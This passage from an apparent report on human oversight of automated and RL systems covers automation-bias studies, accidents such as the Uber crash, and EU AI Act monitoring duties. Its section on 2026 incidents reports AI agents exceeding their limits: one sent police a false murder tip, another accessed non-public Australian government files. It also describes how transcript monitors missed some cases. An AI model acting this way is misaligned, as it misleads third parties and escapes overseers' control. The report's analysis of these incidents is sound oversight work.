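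But practice with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong advice. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its recommendation, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which students who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more often when no alarm had sounded. Monitors apparently need practice with each kind of failure, because learning to distrust one function does not make them distrust the others.

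In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a larger experiment on wrong diagnoses, with 88 students and a newer version of the same simulation. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Everyone then received a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong advice (about 20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

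The early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, and restoring that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92% for the others. Bainbridge warned against causing extra failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. In this experiment, the loss of trust was temporary and the better checking continued. Her warning still makes sense for live systems, where a staged failure could cause harm, but a company can stage failures in a simulator.

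Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students followed the wrong advice. Six had not looked at all of the readings they needed. The other five had, so a company that judged its monitors by which screens they opened would have classed them as careful. But four of the five could not correctly report what the readings showed. For example, three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student had understood the evidence and followed the advice anyway.

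*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias occurs in beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." This seems to contradict the two experiments, which Manzey also worked on, but the findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. Practice greatly reduced the errors it targeted, but some people still made them. The experiments also used students and tested them the same day they saw the failures, so they don't show whether the benefit would last through months of normal operation.

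### Courses about AI

Hospitals may find it easier to send staff on a general course about AI than to build a simulator. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

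The doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This average probably understates the effect of bad advice, because both groups had sound recommendations for the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

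The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced automation bias. It shows only that 20 hours of instruction did not remove it. Research on automation bias among students early in their medical training is also limited, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise combining a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a chatbot application.

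General courses may help people make better use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent studies suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive training in AI. But a monitor mainly needs to recognize bad advice, which is a different skill.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but cadets were no more willing to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show which part of their background helped.

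A company can also change what people see when they make a decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained to use AI. Each doctor received six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light color for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

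Qazi and colleagues call this a behavioral nudge, but it also gave the doctors a second opinion, because the score and color came from the average rating of three other language models. That should work well for errors that researchers insert into one model's answer, but it would help less with a mistake that all of the models make. The ten networks in BCOOLER's guardrail have the same weakness.

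### Which kind of training helps most

The experiments used different people and tasks, so it would be wrong to rank the kinds of training by comparing numbers across studies. Comparisons within a study are more informative:

| Training | Failure in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Errors in three of six recommendations | Score 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Training on the system and a warning | First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault |
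| The same, plus practice with missed alarms | First missed alarm | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Training on the system and a warning | Wrong diagnosis, 2010 experiment | 20% followed it |
| The same, plus one earlier wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, 2010 experiment | 4.5% followed it |

The students who were warned that the aid could fail, but never saw it fail, had spent about four hours learning to diagnose the system's faults by hand. They still did much worse than the students who had seen the aid fail. This is the best evidence that practice with failures adds something that instruction doesn't.

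System-specific training is still necessary, because people can't reject a wrong diagnosis unless they know how to make a correct one themselves. Such training may also explain why only 20% of the students without failure experience followed the wrong diagnosis in 2010, compared with 74% of all students in 2008. Only people who had passed a test of manual diagnosis could take part in the 2010 experiment, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

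For a system like BCOOLER, practice might include a sensor that sticks without setting off an alarm, and a recommended setting that looks reasonable but is based on a wrong reading. Doctors could practice with doses that are only moderately wrong, which the intensive-care simulation did not include. Festor and colleagues suggest a short briefing on a system's benefits, limits and legal status to help doctors resist pressure from coworkers, but they have not tested one.

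Operators can't use a simulator to practice for faults its designers haven't thought of, and written procedures can't cover every case. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for diagnosing faults. She also pointed out that operators gain experience on the job when alarms are frequent. People who monitor a system that almost never fails don't get this experience, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

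## Cases where missing or inadequate monitoring led to harm

Investigators have described three failures of human monitoring in unusual detail. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. None of these systems used RL, but they are evidence about monitoring because in each case somebody was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, and official reports explain why that didn't happen. The language-model agents that caused trouble in 2026 are closer to RL systems because their developers train them partly with RL.

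| Case | How far the system learned | Who was meant to watch | What they mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, 2003 | Not at all | The battery's crew | Training on false alarms |
| Uber test car, 2018 | It learned to recognize objects before use | One operator in the driver's seat | Attention |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | It learned from past applications | Tax officials | The reasons for a risk score |
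| Language-model agents, 2026 | Training included RL | Staff at the AI companies | Timely warning |

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In 2003, its software classified objects using rules that engineers had written about features such as speed and flight path. The crew could require Patriot to wait for their approval before each launch, or let it fire automatically unless they intervened.

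On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. They sent it an electronic request to identify itself. The jet didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed, and they fired. A British military board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide.

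Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book about autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody ordered the system to fire, but it was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

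The first crew followed its Army training, which, according to the British board, taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general types of threat but included little about the threats crews would meet in Iraq or how to recognize a false alarm. This crew also had limited information about the airspace, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and it relied on a neighboring battery for contact with headquarters.

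False alarms should have been a central part of the training because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The table shows what an alarm would have meant at three invented false-alarm rates, if Patriot also detected every real missile:

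| Friendly flights that set off a false alarm | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

Even if a classifier correctly identified 999 of every 1,000 friendly planes, most of its alarms would still have been false. A crew that had practiced mainly against simulated attacks would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms. The board members called for operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

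John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews for years after the shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Engineers automated as much as they could and left people to supervise the system, without asking whether people could do that job. The Army then trained crews mainly through drills. Repeating a fixed routine makes a crew faster but doesn't teach it to recognize the rare case in which the routine is wrong. Hawley argues that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than the Army assumed, and that automation had encouraged the Army to expect less of its crews.

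More practice with failures would have helped only if it had included wrong diagnoses, such as a friendly plane labeled as a missile. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with missed alarms didn't help students reject a wrong diagnosis.

Better training would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board believed that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But even a well-trained crew might not have waited, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them in that time. The board also found other contributing faults, including the plane's failed identification equipment and overly broad classification rules, and fixing one of those might have been enough to save the plane.

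It is less clear that training in judgment would have saved the Hornet, because nobody assessed that target and decided to shoot. The people involved would have needed to know what readying the launchers did in automatic mode, which is knowledge of the specific system rather than of air defense in general. Requiring approval before each launch would have given them another chance to stop, though only a short one.

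### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Engineers had trained the system to recognize objects, and it did not keep learning as it drove. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over when necessary.

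The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in a 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system recognized that a collision was imminent and began a one-second wait |
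| 0.2 | The wait ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait to keep the car from braking hard whenever the system detected a danger that wasn't there. At 43 miles an hour, a car covers about 76 feet in 1.2 seconds. Had the car instead braked hard over that distance, at 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, it would have slowed to about 16 miles an hour. It was still going about 39 when it hit her.

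Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, including most of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The car was traveling at 44 miles an hour and was about 360 feet from Herzberg when the radar first detected her. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard would have needed about 250 feet to stop.

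The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for doing little to keep its operators attentive. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining operator also had to read messages on a dashboard screen and mark events for engineers to review, so the job itself required looking away from the road some of the time. Uber banned phone use while driving and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

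The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention doesn't explain this failure very well. Complacency built up over many uneventful drives seems a more likely explanation, although nobody can be sure why the operator picked up a phone that night.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving group, had written to senior colleagues five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were often in accidents, usually because of an operator's poor behavior or the technology, and recommended going back to two operators. Miller did not have the authority to make that change alone.

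Better monitoring would probably have prevented this death, and the case for this is stronger than it is for the Patriot shootings. A second operator might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian. Regular checks of the camera recordings could have identified distracted operators earlier. Uber adopted both measures afterward and began monitoring the camera live.

Automatic braking would have been more reliable protection than either. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving so that the two would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second wait. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment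 in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. For years, it wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. The government has since recognized roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages while trying to repay debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

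Amnesty International examined the software in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). From 2013, the authority used a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty calls the model "self-learning." It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, which is supervised learning, not RL.

A model like this can still create a feedback loop, as can software that uses arrest records to assign police patrols. If officials check more applicants from one group, they will find more errors in that group, and the next version of the model may rate it as riskier. The public record doesn't show how large this effect was in the Dutch model.

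One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of applicants' nationality.

Officials were nominally in charge because they reviewed every high-scoring application, but Amnesty found that they received no information about why the model had scored an application as high-risk. They could not tell whether the score came from a missing document, an unlikely number of childcare hours or a foreign passport. They could ask the parent for more evidence, but they could not judge whether the high score was justified.

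The lack of an explanation may also have made a high score look more meaningful than it was. An official who saw only "high risk" had to guess the reasons for it. If the system had shown that an applicant's nationality raised the score, the official could at least have objected to that.

Some officials probably wouldn't have objected, since the Data Protection Authority found that staff also used nationality when they investigated suspected organized fraud. A human reviewer can't be expected to correct a bias that the institution shares. An outside auditor could have found the bias without inspecting the model's internals, by comparing how often officials found real errors among the Dutch and non-Dutch applicants the model had selected.

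Most of the damage also came from people's decisions. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice," 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, describes how the authority applied the law. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove they had paid all of that share, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A hypothetical parent who had received €9,000 but could not prove they had paid €200 of their share would owe the full €9,000. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it labeled grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest.

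A separate fraud team caused some of the best-known cases without a risk score. It investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients. One such case, which began in 2014, affected about 300 families. Other wrongful demands date from before 2013, when the model did not yet exist.

Better information for reviewers would therefore have prevented some of the harm, mainly to parents whom the model had flagged for a bad reason. It would not have changed how much the authority demanded from a parent who had made a small mistake. Legislators, senior officials and judges could have changed that. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

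In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly toward the 300 or so families and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Like the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, Palmen knew enough to spot a fault but lacked the power to stop it.

### Language-model agents in 2026

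The people responsible for the next two systems had the authority to stop them, but found out too late. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police site with a form for tips.

Claude wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, based on Anthropic's account, that the page contained no description of the killer.

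ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions for the task, which told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive," but did not rule out submitting forms. An engineer who took "destructive" to mean deleting data might not have realized that it should also cover sending a detective a few false sentences, and guardrails can miss harms for the same reason.

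The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to an investigator. The police did not explain why, so the spam marking can't be counted as a safeguard. If the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department told reporters that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators."

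A month earlier, on June 18, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI noticed in mid-August and told the government on September 10. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the prime minister was angry about the delay.

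In both cases, the delay had two parts:

| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | July 18 | June 18 |
| Company noticed | September 28, after 72 days | Mid-August, after about 58 days |
| Company told those affected | October 7, 9 days later | September 10, about 26 days later |
| Total delay | 81 days | 84 days |

The two delays were almost equally long, but the companies would need different remedies to shorten them. Nearly 90% of the Philadelphia delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If it had called the police the day it learned of the tip, they would have heard only nine days sooner. In the Australian case, almost a third of the delay came after OpenAI had noticed. More monitoring staff would not have shortened that part, which depended on when OpenAI chose to tell the government.

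Both companies gave a similar reason for waiting. Anthropic wrote that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. It gave the date as October 8, while the police and most reports gave October 7. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The owner of an affected system may have to preserve logs or fix a fault, and can start doing both before anyone knows all the facts, although a company does need some time to confirm that an incident is real.

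The recipients of a warning can also cause delays. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, reports that OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff checked for messages once a day. Someone read it on September 11. The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after the email arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. An urgent warning needs to go to someone who expects such warnings and knows what to do with them.

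Neither the police nor the Australian government found the problem on their own. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for nearly three months, marked as spam, and learned what it was only when Anthropic told them. People outside the company that runs an agent can rarely recognize the agent's work, so early detection depends mostly on that company.

Incidents are hard to detect in large volumes of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. An error had given the models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering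 transcripts to share with METR. The first scan had missed that set of transcripts entirely.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working eight hours a day and spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years to review them all. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse.

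That result is somewhat reassuring about serious cases. But only a very poor search would miss incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so finding them again doesn't show how well the search would find unfamiliar kinds. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which might overlook conduct that a person would object to. And the search took place months after some of the actions, too late to prevent any harm they caused.

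A check has to run before the form is submitted to prevent a false tip, because nobody can reliably retract a message that police may already have read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check, an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. As described, it might have missed the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was supposed to be visiting web pages.

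Anthropic has also built tools that, in tests, blocked all the actions it disclosed in October. That is the least such tools should do, because the engineers already knew what those actions looked like. Anthropic appears to accept this, as Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these."

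Better monitoring would therefore probably have prevented or at least shortened these incidents, but the effect depends on the kind of monitoring. If Claude had needed approval before sending anything to a government site, a person could easily have stopped the false tip. Reading the transcripts the next morning would have been too late to stop it, but the police could have learned within days that it was false.

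The direct harm appears to have been small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases disclosed that day had "minimal real-world impact." Besides the tip, those cases include unauthorized actions on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic was describing its own conduct, but the police account of the tip fits the claim. The Australian government had a more serious complaint, because somebody else's software had reached non-public files and the government could not begin to assess the damage for almost three months.

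It is also uncertain how much RL contributed to these incidents. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence," in which Claude keeps going when it should stop. That could easily result from training that rewards finished tasks. But Anthropic thinks the false tip was different, and that Claude was just producing example content. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing past training and evaluation runs, and if the agent was in training at the time, its policy may still have been changing. These incidents are failures to monitor systems trained partly by RL, but RL did not necessarily cause them.

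### The missing record of harm from live RL control

There is little public evidence that RL has caused serious harm when directly controlling factories, financial trading or vehicles. No well-known official investigation has traced a death, an injury or a large trading loss to an RL-trained policy. The nearest examples are much milder. BCOOLER sometimes broke its comfort limits, though about as often as the controller it replaced, and drivers in one of DiDi's test cities may have earned slightly less. German drivers paid more for gasoline where competing stations had adopted pricing software, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that software used RL.

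On August 1, 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million after a faulty update made its automated trading system send millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, found that the system had sent 97 internal emails about an error before trading opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alarms. The system was ordinary software, so the case is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but a trading policy trained that way could fail just as quickly, and its monitors could miss warnings in the same way.

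This is probably partly because there has been little opportunity for harm. Rawat's survey found few confirmed uses, most of them narrow, and the companies involved usually kept an older system ready to take over. They also tended to choose tasks where a single mistake, such as a badly chosen video or a bid that is 5% too high, does little harm. Liveline's own report of no safety incidents in its factories is consistent with this.

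Harm can also be too small for any one person to notice. If the fall in driver income in DiDi's City V was real, a driver who normally earned $1,000 a week would have lost about $7.40. No driver could tell that loss from an ordinary slow week. Only DiDi could detect it, because only the company could compare weeks of trips under both dispatchers, and it had no obligation to publish the comparison. Competitors, advertisers and customers are in much the same position as these drivers.

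The cause of an obvious harm may still be unclear. An investigator examining a damaged machine will ask what setting it received, but may have no reason to ask whether the setting came from a rule engineers chose or from a learned policy. The company may consider that a trade secret. Outsiders are still unsure whether Google's data-center cooling, one of the most famous applications attributed to RL, actually uses it.

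The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence that disasters haven't happened than that small losses haven't. A crash or a $460 million trading loss attracts investigators with the power to demand records, so a similar event caused by RL would have a fair chance of becoming public. An RL policy that costs thousands of people a few dollars each could run for years without anyone outside the company finding out.

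## What law and voluntary rules require of human monitors

A law can require the company running an automated system to look for small harms that outsiders may never notice. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which will require companies and public bodies to have trained people oversee certain AI systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. EU rules for automated trading are narrower, but they already apply and define monitoring much more precisely.

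### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a treatment system is a deployer, and a ride-hailing company that builds its own dispatcher is both. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers must supply the tools for oversight and deployers must supply the people. Both duties apply only to systems legally classified as "high-risk."

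Article 14 covers design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not specify how many anomalies human monitors have to catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection against it, since most students in the life-support experiment missed the first failure despite a warning. The article sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

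Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This is close to the definition of a trained monitor, but the article doesn't specify whether competence means knowing the field, the system or both. Deployers may organize their own staff, so the Act sets no minimum hours of training and no limit on how many systems one person may watch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart can show who has authority, but not whether those people can recognize a bad decision.

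Deployers must also monitor the system while it is in use. If they have reason to think it poses a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

### Logs and systems that keep learning

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but lists their required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. A log could therefore comply without recording the probability of each action, which an auditor needs for off-policy evaluation.

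Article 12 also does not expressly require a log to identify which version of a policy made each decision, though an auditor needs that information to explain the decision. A value table like DiDi's, which changes every ten seconds, would go through about 1.6 million versions in six months.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires its provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The provider must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

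Suppose a high-risk scheduling system gives the best shifts to the workers with the highest ratings. Workers with poor shifts may then get lower ratings and even worse shifts. The rule in Article 15 covers this loop only if the system learns from the new ratings while in use. The same loop can occur if the system's policy is frozen, and other parts of the Act, such as its rules on risk management, might still help in that case. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

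The Act also requires providers to keep collecting information after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, cites systems that keep learning as one reason. Under Article 43, a provider can describe in advance how learning will change a system, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment. This is practical for a company that updates a policy every few hours, but it is hard to see how anyone could write a useful description for a neural network in which a single update can change the preferred action in 10% of states.

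### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 8, changed the timetable. It took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Since February 2, 2025, and weaker since July 2026 |
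| General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules, including many on transparency | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

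In December 2026, no hospital or employer has a duty under Article 26 to appoint a trained monitor. The AI literacy rule does apply, but as amended it only requires organizations to support their staff in developing their knowledge, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general course on AI would probably satisfy this rule, although the doctors in Pakistan who had taken one still did worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong.

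Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the standard on human oversight may largely determine what Article 14 means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

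Many systems already in use may remain exempt from the rules after 2027. A provider that lawfully releases one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030.

The amending law doesn't settle whether learning counts as a change in design. Under continual learning, a policy's parameters keep changing, while its reward and training method may stay the same. If only the reward and training method count as design, a company could release a policy in November 2027 and let it learn for years without having to comply with Article 14.

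### Uses of RL outside the high-risk list

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas in which a system's purpose can make it high-risk, including employment, critical infrastructure and essential services. The first four rows below are examples from the European Commission's *Employment* and *Critical Infrastructure* pages. The other rows are inferences from the law.

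| Use | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting each ride-hailing driver's pay by ratings and speed | Yes | It sets the terms of people's work |
| Suggesting busy areas to food couriers | No | Couriers can ignore it without penalty |
| Adjusting traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Forecasting demand on an electricity grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Recommending sepsis treatment | Probably | It would usually count as a medical device |
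| Bidding for ads, choosing videos or setting store prices | Usually not | These uses are generally outside the eight areas |

Ride dispatch is harder to classify. The Act covers systems that assign work based on a person's behavior or traits. DiDi's location values describe places, but its matching formula also includes the probability that a trip will go ahead. If a similar European system predicted that probability from each driver's past refusals, it would be assigning work partly based on individual behavior and would probably be high-risk.

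Energy-saving controllers will often be exempt. Under the July amendments, a system used solely to optimize performance counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. An RL policy for cooling a data center would probably fall outside the list if a separate system reliably prevented dangerous overheating.

The infrastructure examples accompany draft guidelines, so they could change. One example is a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission acknowledges that errors could mislead market participants and affect the grid's stability, but excludes the system because its link to harm is indirect. Much of the harm that RL can cause is also indirect, since it comes from how people or other systems respond to a long series of decisions.

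Under the EU AI Act, chatbots and coding agents are high-risk only when their intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not have required anyone to monitor GPT-4o for flattery, though developers of the most powerful models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

Factory machines have their own EU law. The amendments removed them from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and require the Commission to add comparable requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Financial trading is not on the Act's high-risk list, but firms that trade by algorithm already have detailed monitoring duties.

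### Trading rules

EU Regulation 2017/589 has applied to investment firms since January 2018. It covers any algorithm that decides how to place orders, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them by RL. Among other things, a firm must:

- employ enough people who understand its algorithms, its trading strategies, its legal duties, and how to monitor and test its systems
- give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the traders
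- have a person chosen by senior management approve each new algorithm and each substantial update
- monitor trading in real time, through both the trader in charge and an independent risk function
- generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event
- be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality."

Knight Capital lost an average of roughly $850,000 every five seconds during its trading failure, so even a delay that short can be expensive. Under these rules, a similar firm would need real-time alerts, someone responsible for acting on them and a way to cancel its orders. Knight's internal warning emails would not have been enough. An inspector can check how quickly an alert appeared and whether the kill function works, but the regulation can't ensure that the person on duty understands the alert.

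Other industries could copy the staffing and approval rules more easily than the five-second alert. A runaway trading program is immediately visible in the number and price of its orders, whereas a treatment policy that slightly raises the risk of death, or a chatbot that gradually encourages a delusion, gives no such signal. With continual learning, someone also has to decide when many small changes add up to a "substantial update."

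### Automated management of platform workers

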